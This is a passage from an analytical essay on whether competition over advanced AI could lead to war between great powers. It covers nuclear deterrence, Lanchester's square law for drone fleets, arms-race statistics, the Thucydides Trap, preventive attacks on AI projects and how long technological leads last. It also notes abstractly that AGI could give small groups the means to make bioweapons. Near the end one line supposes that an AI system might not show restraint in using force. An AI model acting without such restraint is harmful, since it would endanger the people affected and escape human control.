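The weakest part of this argument is its timing. Building new submarines takes years. If AI compressed decades of sensor research into a few years, as in OpenAI's scenario, one country might have a temporary opportunity to strike. Fearon accepts that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisations, and that the rush to restore deterrence could be dangerous. Even so, he thinks leaders would be unlikely to plan an attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will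 strike first.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can win if it is willing to accept more risk than its opponent.

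The earlier comparison of gains and losses for a bid for AI dominance works here too. If *V* is now the value to a government of getting its way, *C* the cost to it of a nuclear war and *r* the risk of one, standing firm is worthwhile if

(1 − *r*)*V* > *rC*, or *r* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

If Kim Jong Un thinks losing power would be as bad as a nuclear war, so that *V* equals *C*, he would accept a risk of up to 50%. If the American government thinks a nuclear war would be 99 times as bad as removing him would be good, it would accept at most 1%. These numbers are invented, but adding American tanks would not change the result, because the formula does not include tanks.

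AI could still affect the auction by changing *C*. If better targeting and missile defences cut the damage America expected to a tenth, the highest risk it would accept would rise from 1% to about 9%. That would not outbid Kim, but it might be enough in a dispute where the two sides' stakes were closer, such as one over Taiwan. Fearon's reasoning is therefore more convincing about invasion than about coercion. It also leaves open whether one country could dominate by outgrowing the rest, as Forethought imagines, since such a country would not need to invade anyone.

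Fearon expects AGI to help in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over territory that a nuclear power could bear to lose. He cites Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Overall, he guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better-aimed fire can hit them. Fear of hidden cyberattacks might also discourage governments from starting wars, since they could not be sure their own systems would work.

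### Weapons in many hands

Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AGI will give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist whom nobody can identify has much less to fear from releasing a disease than a government, which risks retaliation and infecting its own people. If AGI allowed anyone to design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to, that would be eighty people.

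The same method leads to an alarming forecast about mass killing by small groups. Most people who wanted to kill on this scale have lacked the skill, and AGI could supply it. Fearon notes that attackers have had to both manufacture a biological agent and spread it, and that these separate obstacles also make a plot easier to detect. A pathogen that spread by itself could get around them. He also expects small groups to use AI for propaganda, which would probably increase distrust and make it harder for societies to deal with any of these problems.

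The United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, and Fearon thinks the United States and China may have a similar interest now. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) makes the same case and cites a promising precedent, the November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Controls on biology would require them to give up more, because the research that could help a terrorist also leads to medicines.

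### Four competitions in war

Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to war below the nuclear level in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They divide warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For each one, they ask what would happen if human brainpower were no longer a bottleneck. This is a generous assumption about AI, so any obstacle they still find would probably hinder weaker AI too.

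Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help armies find their enemies by combining data from many sensors. But the side in hiding can use AI too. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their idea of "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, whereas AI could run such deceptions continuously. Burdette and colleagues expect neither side to win this competition for good, because combining sensor data is so hard and no computer can analyse information it doesn't have.

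The RAND team expects armies to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than adopt a single AI general or swarms that make all their own decisions. It expects this because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, also treat this difference in knowledge as a basis of mission command, and they propose using AI to condense the reports that travel up the chain of command. If AI did that well enough, headquarters would know more and have less reason to delegate, at least while its communications worked.

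In cyberwarfare, attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more in the long term, mainly by writing code with fewer flaws. Attackers will still be able to penetrate some networks, according to their findings as reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire.

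Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, reaches a more worrying conclusion by similar reasoning. He gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had the large, lasting effects that people predicted: attackers could not be confident of the results, secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts. He argues that AI will mainly relieve the shortage of experts, which he says has been the most important of the three.

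Both forecasts could be right. Attackers can use AI against the software that power stations and banks already run, while defenders may need years to replace it. But neither forecast follows from a list of causes alone. We also need evidence about how organisations adopt technology to judge how quickly each side will act.

### How numbers can beat quality

The RAND team's most striking finding is that cheap machines could defeat better ones by sheer numbers. They rely on the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. It describes a battle in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. A larger force then has two advantages, since it fires more shots and the enemy has to divide its own fire among more targets. Fighting strength is

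*S* = *qN*²,

where *N* is the number of units and *q* is their quality, meaning how fast each one destroys enemy units. Twice the number therefore offsets four times the quality.

ScienceBlog gives an example from the report in which 300 excellent autonomous jets fight 950 cheaper drones, and each jet is worth nine drones in quality.

| Force | Quality | Number | Strength (quality × number²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
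| Jets | 9 | 300 | 810,000 |
| Drones | 1 | 950 | 902,500 |

The drones win, and about 304 survive if the battle continues until every jet is destroyed. They lose 646 to destroy 300 jets, so the jets' nine-to-one advantage in quality gives them only about two kills for each loss. The result is close, since 850 drones would have a strength of 722,500 and would lose to the jets.

Burdette and colleagues take the nine-to-one figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have offset it. AI changes the cost of fielding a larger fleet. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The same money would buy 4.7 times as many robotic aircraft, which by the square law would offset a 22-fold advantage in quality.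 Robotic aircraft also need no trained pilots, and an air force could store them for years, like missiles.

The law fails when units cannot all fight at once. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that adding forces stops helping when they have no more room to move and fire. If the battle becomes a series of duels, strength is quality times number. The jets would then have a strength of 2,700 against 950, and would win with about 194 left. The law also assumes continuous fire, but a side that fires a large salvo of missiles first might destroy most of the enemy's force before it can fire back. If the jets could shoot from beyond the drones' range, having more drones would not help.

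The equation leaves out tactics, such as those used against the Me 262. American pilots often attacked the jets during take-off and landing, when they were slow, so they countered German quality partly by avoiding a fight on equal terms. The square law is better evidence that numbers will matter more as robots become cheap than it is for any particular ratio. Burdette and colleagues still expect expensive aircraft and weapons to have important roles.

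### Past cases inside the causes

People who forecast from causes still rely on history, because they learned many of their causal rules from past wars. The RAND team's view that nine to one is about the largest possible advantage over an advanced rival comes largely from a comparison of two aeroplanes. If AI could make a fighter 25 times as good as its opponents, they would need five times as many fighters to match it. Fearon's expectation that nuclear weapons prevent invasion likewise depends on how a few governments have behaved since 1945. In August 2024 Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Fearon can explain this because he makes an exception for territory that is not vital, but it is harder to judge which territory is vital before an invasion than after it.

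Still, reasoning from causes has an important advantage over a single analogy because people can test each part separately. The speed of light and the difficulty of sensor fusion do not depend on whether AI resembles the atomic bomb. Claims about them deserve more confidence than claims about what Kim would risk to stay in power. The agreement among these sources deserves somewhat less confidence than their number suggests, because Geist co-wrote the RAND report and is also one of Fearon's main authorities on first strikes.

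Another problem with forecasting from limits on knowledge is that an AI could face those limits and still far outperform people. A poker player can take all her opponents' money over an evening without seeing their cards. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people working together at a hundred times human speed, which would be far more capable than any human organisation without being omniscient. If an attacker chose between two routes by Fearon's coin toss, such an AI could not predict the route, but it could prepare for both.

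Fearon shows that AGI probably can't make a first strike safe, but a leader might still attempt one. In the example of the hundred targets, the attacker has only a 37% chance of complete success. Most leaders would refuse those odds, but one who expected certain defeat from waiting might accept them.

### What leaders believe

Whether anyone tries depends partly on what leaders believe AI can do, as the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the Perry World House collection. For the AI race to cause a war, he reasons, some leader must want to use force and then decide that an attack is worth the risk. If Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States would soon be able to disarm them, they might attack American data centres even if Fearon was right and the danger was imaginary. Mueller cites Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who consider the opposite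 case, in which a leading country attacks to preserve its advantage.

Mueller therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell the military power AI will bring, at least while its rival feels insecure. This would be difficult for the American government, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make the largest claims and have more influence than the government on what people believe. Even accurate information might not be enough to prevent war, since Mueller attributes most major wars in good part to poor decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information.

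Physics and computer science are little help in predicting such decisions, and here Mueller himself turns to history. He finds it fairly reassuring, because wars between states have been rare, especially in the past eighty years, and leaders tend to avoid large risks when they recognise them. But he also cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders were desperate enough to start a disastrous war with the United States, and thinks Chinese leaders might be similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

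## Do arms races and shifts of power lead to war?

Researchers have counted how often arms races ended in war, but their figures bear on AI only if the competition in AI is an arms race or closely resembles one. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) defines an arms race as two or more countries raising military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other and not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable forces and closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put the normal growth of military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and its growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 or 25%.

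### Is there an AI arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies this definition and concludes that there is no AI arms race. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable and closely linked rivals, but thinks their spending does not meet the definition. By one estimate, the American military spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Private firms spent much more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

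That estimate dates from 2020. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones. The two figures don't count the same things, but together they imply growth of about 18% a year, which is fast enough for an arms race. However, Wallace's measure uses total military spending, and $13.4 billion is less than 1.5% of an American defence budget of about a trillion dollars. For AI alone to raise that budget's growth from 5% to 10%, the United States would have to spend an extra $50 billion on AI in a single year.

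Total military spending is closer to the threshold. In January 2026 President Trump called for a $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, about 50% more than the year before. China's official military budget has been growing by around 7% a year, which is between Wallace's normal and arms-race ranges. The two countries may therefore be approaching an ordinary arms race in which AI is a small part of the spending, but Scharre's conclusion about military spending on AI still holds.

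Spending may not be the right test. A navy had to pay for every battleship it added, but an army can use an AI model that a company has already trained for its commercial customers. AI could therefore change the military balance a great deal with little change in defence budgets. Scharre's argument is a good reason not to apply arms-race statistics directly to AI, but it gives little reason to think the risk of war is low.

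He still considers the competition dangerous, but prefers to call it a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe. Armies may hand decisions to machines for fear that slower forces will lose, until the fighting moves too fast for people to control or stop. They may also skip tests to field a system early. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the US military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem in the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Such accidents could start a war between countries that had never been in an arms race by Wallace's definition.

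Countries can also race against a rival that isn't racing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* gives two examples. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, but a 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four and the United States about forty. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared a German bomb, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. AI makes such mistakes easier because a government can fake progress in software more easily than it can fake a missile.

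### From 82% to 23%

Wallace studied which of 99 serious disputes between countries became wars. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each country's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race by this measure, compared with three of the other 71.

Paul Diehl's 1983 reply, also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this result on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Diehl counted an arms race only where both countries had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. Three of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race led to war (23%), compared with nine of the 73 others (12%). If arms races made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in ten.

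Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, explains why the two results differ so much. Wallace never published his measure in a form that others could check. He also multiplied the two countries' growth rates, which can make a one-sided build-up count as a "race". Growth of 30% in one country and 3% in the other gives a product of 90, the same as growth of about 9.5% in both. Finally, he counted each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was nearly over, so a few very large wars supplied most of his evidence.

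In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by running the test with several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link every time, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test using Diehl's measure, 31 of 257 disputes ended in war. If arms races had no effect, between six and seven of those wars should have followed an arms race, but 14 did.

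Miller has since repeated the analysis on a much larger set of confrontations between rivals, counting a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people. He calls his measure of military build-ups unfinished, but his result is close to Sample's.

| Study | Cases | War after an arms race | War without one | Ratio of the rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 99 serious disputes | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
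| Diehl | 86 major-power disputes | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 257 major-power disputes | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Miller | 2,324 confrontations between rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

Wallace's 82% is the least reliable of these figures. In all three later results, between a fifth and about a quarter of disputes ended in war after an arms race, compared with about a tenth otherwise. These results are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same wars.

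In the same data, the share of wars that followed an arms race was 88% (23 of 26) in Wallace's sample, 45% in Sample's, 25% in Diehl's, and only 10% in Miller's. Great powers can afford to build up their forces quickly, and Miller's data include many rivals that can't. An arms race may be a useful warning sign, but its absence is very weak evidence that war is unlikely.

### What happens when the denominator changes

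All these percentages give the chance that a dispute will become a war, not the chance that an arms race will. An arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes would not appear in the data, so this method cannot show when an arms race has kept the peace in this way. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, call this a selection effect.

Its possible size is easy to work out, because

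wars per decade = confrontations per decade × share that become wars.

An arms race can make each confrontation more likely to become a war and still reduce the risk of war, if it makes confrontations rarer. Suppose two rivals have five confrontations a decade without an arms race, and 8% of them become wars, as in Miller's data. They can expect 0.4 wars a decade. With an arms race the share rises to 21%, but if the race also cut confrontations to one a decade, they could expect only about 0.2 wars.

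Gibler and colleagues checked whether this happens by looking for arms races among pairs of rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to go to war. That counts against the idea that arming deters conflict, at least for the conventional arms races they studied. Nuclear weapons may work differently, but there are too few nuclear rivalries to test this well.

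Counting by year instead of by arms race also changes the estimated risk of war. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships from about 1898 to 1912 and were at war in 1914. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons for about forty years and never fought each other directly. Half of these races ended in war, but that is one war in about 54 years of racing, or roughly 2% a year. A forecaster who wants the risk for the next five years needs the yearly rate, but people usually quote the share of races that ended in war.

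None of these counts shows that arms races cause wars. Governments that expect a war usually arm for it, so the expectation could produce both the race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), replying to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, wrote that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Miller suspects that both arms races and wars result from underlying disputes, especially over territory, but he also thinks arming worsens these disputes by deepening mistrust and strengthening hardliners at home.

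To separate these explanations, researchers have to know why countries were arming. They often use a long-standing rivalry as a stand-in for the motive. Ioannis Nioutsikos thinks the debate has reached a stalemate. He proposes using statistics only to find periods when two countries were both building up their forces, then studying each period in detail to see whether the countries were reacting to each other.

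If arms races precede wars mainly because they reveal hostility, then an AI boom that companies are financing for profit is much weaker evidence of hostility than a boom in battleships was. Using Sample's table to estimate the risk of war from the growth in American and Chinese AI investment would therefore be a mistake. The two countries' hostility over Taiwan, which existed long before the boom, is a better reason for concern.

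### When one power overtakes another

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, bases his forecast on the balance of power rather than on spending. In *Destined for War* (2017), he lists 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and he finds that 12 ended in war. He calls this pattern the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens' growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. Analysts of AI often borrow Allison's figure of 75% because AI might help China overtake the United States or help the United States pull further ahead.

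Even if every case belongs on the list, sixteen is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. Neither of the two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunited Germany within Europe, led to war. For these two cases, the formula that Freitas-Groff used for events that have never happened gives a 17% rate of war, but a figure based on so few cases is little more than a guess.

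Critics also dispute which cases to include. If Germany's peaceful rise since 1990 counts, it is hard to see why China overtaking Japan as Asia's largest economy around 2010 does not. Historians remember power shifts that led to war much better than those that didn't, so any list drawn up from memory will probably make war look too likely.

Allison treats the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, but the political scientist Joseph Nye points out that Germany also feared Russia's growing power. Japan in 1941 also fits Allison's list poorly, since its economy was a fraction of the size of America's and it had no prospect of displacing the United States. If these two cases and one other don't belong on the list, the share of cases that ended in war falls to nine of 13, or 69%.

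These corrections weaken Allison's count, but they don't suggest that shifts of power are harmless. In 1914 and 1941, governments that believed their position would get worse chose to fight before it did. This mechanism differs from the one in Allison's title and is closer to what people fear about AI.

Unlike Allison's list, *The War Ledger* (1980), by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, includes cases in which no power was overtaking another. Organski and Kugler compared the strongest powers in successive periods from 1860 and found war in five of the ten cases with an overtaking (50%) and in none of the ten without. This is better evidence than Allison's that overtaking matters, but it comes from an even smaller sample.

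### Why a fast shift is more dangerous

War is costly, so two governments that agree about who would win should both prefer to settle. James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War" examines why they sometimes don't. One reason is that each side has secrets about its own strength and can gain by bluffing. Another is that a country growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

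The second problem can be put in a simple formula. Let *p* be a declining country's chance of winning a war today, *q* its chance if it waits, and *c* the cost of the war as a share of what is at stake. Fighting now is worth about *p* − *c*, and waiting is worth about *q*, because the country will have to accept a settlement that reflects its weaker position. War becomes tempting when

*p* − *q* > *c*,

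unless the rising country can offer enough today to make up the difference.

A fast shift of power can tempt the declining country to attack when an equally large but slow shift would not. Suppose the country has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would do it damage worth 20% of what is at stake. If its chance of winning will fall to 5% within a year, it loses 45 points by waiting and 20 by fighting, so it has a reason to attack. If the same fall takes thirty years, it loses only 1.5 points for each year it waits, so it can accept a concession this year and still fight next year on almost the same terms.

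In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold it to a treaty it had signed earlier, so its rivals might prefer to go to war before it succeeds, even if they would accept a share of the benefits from a country they could trust. Secrecy about what each side's AI can do also raises the risk of war.

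One commenter puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%. Another doubts that rivals would feel threatened in time, because most people would encounter superintelligence as a useful commercial product while its military uses developed out of sight. Fearon doubts that AI would let anyone conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, *q* would not fall far, and his own theory would not predict war.

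### Striking before it is too late

Governments have most often acted on this logic against nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the facilities was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies.

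Iran fits this description. Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. In February 2026 both countries attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. These attacks show that governments are still willing to use force against a technology programme. The return within nine months also suggests that one round of bombing may not achieve the attackers' aims.

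The United States and China also match the description fairly well. They fought each other in Korea, China is highly autocratic, and their foreign policies differ widely. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In the formula above, *c* was low for the countries that attacked Iran and would be enormous for any country that attacked the United States or China. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but didn't.

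Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use three scenarios to examine what would happen if AGI changed the balance of power. They judge war unlikely, but think a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

This may seem backwards, because the country without AGI has more to fear, but the formula suggests an explanation. A country that is behind has a poor chance of winning and faces an enemy that can retaliate, so *p* is low and *c* is high. A country with a monopoly might be able to use its AI to attack with smaller losses and be more likely to succeed, and it would know that this advantage was about to disappear. However, America's nuclear monopoly, the one close precedent, ended without a war, which suggests the opposite.

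Their later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive "attacks" instead of preventive war. Many attacks don't lead to war. For example, Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. We should therefore estimate a higher chance that someone sabotages a rival's AI project than that a war breaks out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. This result depends on the payoffs Root chose, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what governments have done.

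According to Burdette and Demelash, the risk of an attack depends on what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their finding that the risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. Clark thinks people who advise governments face an awkward choice, because persuading leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may also persuade them to attack. Mueller raises the same danger in the Perry World House collection.

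Some evidence for this comes from *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which reports on an exercise in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Unlike real leaders, however, the participants did not have to live with the consequences of their advice.

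*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, gives the best argument that leaders will not reach this point. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and to reach some fields years before others. There would then be no single moment when one country gained complete dominance or its rival had an obvious reason to strike. He also doubts that a strike would work, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is another objection to the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doctrine.

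He adds that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if either side came to believe there was a single threshold ahead. His argument therefore depends on his forecast of slow, uneven progress, which Amodei and others dispute.

Mazarr wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and defending them. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed and hardened data centres, and RAND has proposed a strategy called "AGI Rideout" that relies heavily on such resilience. Protecting the projects in these ways lowers an attacker's chance of success, so it should help even if nobody believes the promises.

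In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The damage is good evidence that cheap weapons can disable expensive computing facilities, and that civilian ownership does not protect them in wartime. But the war had already begun, for reasons unrelated to AI, and neither country was close to building AGI. The strikes were therefore not preventive attacks on AI projects, and no such attack has happened so far.

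### If power shifted faster than in any past case

The arms-race statistics would lose most of their value if AI changed the balance of power within a year or two, because Diehl's measure counts an arms race only after three years of rising budgets. Disputes might still escalate more often between countries that had been arming against each other, because people would still be handling the disputes, but they would have less time to resolve them.

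Allison's figure would become ambiguous if AI sped up a power transition. Suppose that a typical transition takes forty years and carries a 75% chance of war, or about 3.4% a year, and that AI shortens it to two years. If the danger comes from one power overtaking the other, the chance of war stays at 75%, or about 50% a year. If it comes from living for decades beside a hostile rival, the chance over two years is only about 7%. Fearon's theory supports the higher figure, but the historical cases can't show which is right, because all of them were slow.

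Speed also has mixed effects on preventive attacks, strengthening the motive but leaving less time to act. Israel had several years to watch Iraq build a reactor before bombing it in 1981. A government that learned of a rival's breakthrough in AI might have only weeks to decide whether the reports were true and where to strike. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

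The record of nuclear-armed states would probably remain the most reliable guide. They have fought each other, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did at Kargil in 1999, but never in a full-scale war. On Fearon's reasoning, the speed at which power shifts has little to do with this, because the difference between *p* and *q* can never be more than 1. If a nuclear war would harm a country more than winning everything at stake would benefit it, no shift is fast enough to make fighting worthwhile. This record would become a poor guide if AI made it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or if leaders came to believe that it had. The attacks on Iran would then be a closer precedent than the Cold War, because the attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

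## How large and how lasting are technological leads?

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, considers AI that is no more important than electricity. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power, and every developed country now has it. Whether a lead in AI could become domination depends partly on how powerful AI turns out to be, and partly on how far ahead a country can get and how long it can stay there. History offers some evidence about the last two.

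Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that there is no threshold that would make a country supreme if it got there a week early. The importance of a lead depends on the gap in capability, and a country whose AI is always nearly as good as its rival's is unlikely to lose its independence. A lead of a few months can therefore be trivial or enormous, depending on how much the technology improves in that time.

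### How long the second country takes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when countries achieved six technologies that both Cold War superpowers valued for military or symbolic reasons. He roughly estimates how long the second superpower took to follow the first.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
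| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953–55 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

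Bostrom concludes that lags typically last a few months to a few years, but the exact figures depend on the choice of milestone. The Soviet Union tested a bomb containing some fusion fuel in August 1953, and counting it as a hydrogen bomb would cut the Soviet lag from 36 months to nine. The first American in space made only a fifteen-minute suborbital flight, and the United States took ten months to match Yuri Gagarin's orbit. For intercontinental missiles, the choice of milestone even changes which country led. The United States put one into service first, but the Soviet Union had flown one successfully in 1957, more than a year before the Americans managed a full-range flight.

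All six races were between two countries that could afford almost any technology they made a priority, and the one behind often had help from spies. The short lags in the table are therefore evidence about near-equals that were both trying hard. China, which was much poorer, took longer. It tested a fission bomb 19 years after the United States, acquired missiles with several warheads 37 years after, and sent its first astronaut into orbit 42 years after Gagarin's flight.

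Technological leads used to last much longer. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed it, and Europeans took more than a thousand years to learn how to make porcelain. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may now be a closer parallel to AI, because using them requires no new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics discovered the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978. The British lead lasted only a few years, but it was kept secret until 1997, so rivals didn't know there was a lead to respond to.

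### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. Some people think Washington could have won but chose not to. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the United States could have struck first and won automatically, and that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, also thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage but didn't press it, and cites the mathematician John von Neumann's strong support for preventive war.

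Others doubt that the United States could have won so easily. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that the Soviet Union recovered after losing a huge amount of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42. It also had a fairly good air force in 1945, which American bombers would have had to get past. The commenter argues that losing a few cities would not have crippled the country and might have provoked Stalin into overrunning the rest of Europe.

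The small American stockpile supports the sceptics, at least for the first three years. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948, and each one needed a trained team to assemble it. By the time the United States had enough bombs to threaten the Soviet Union's survival, its monopoly was nearly over. A country can therefore invent a weapon four years before its rival but have a much shorter lead in building enough of them to matter.

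The monopoly also gave Washington little control over Soviet behaviour. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they lacked the equipment to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city going. The monopoly was still valuable because it probably made it easier for the United States to shrink its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947 while promising to protect Western Europe.

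The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union even after it lost its monopoly. In 1955 it had more than 2,000, and the Soviet Union had about 200. Yet it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, partly because even a few Soviet bombs that survived an American attack could have destroyed American or allied cities.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues more generally that being much stronger is not enough to impose one's will. The United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a poor example, as he partly concedes, because no modern state has much to gain there. Vietnam is a better example, but in all three wars the stronger side cared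 less about the outcome than its enemies did and limited the harm it was willing to inflict. An AI system, or a government that feared for its survival, might not show the same restraint.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become exponentially more complex since the late nineteenth century, which has made advanced ones harder to imitate, even for a country that steals the designs. They disagree with the many scholars who believe that countries that are behind can catch up cheaply by copying, and that globalisation and the internet have made this easier.

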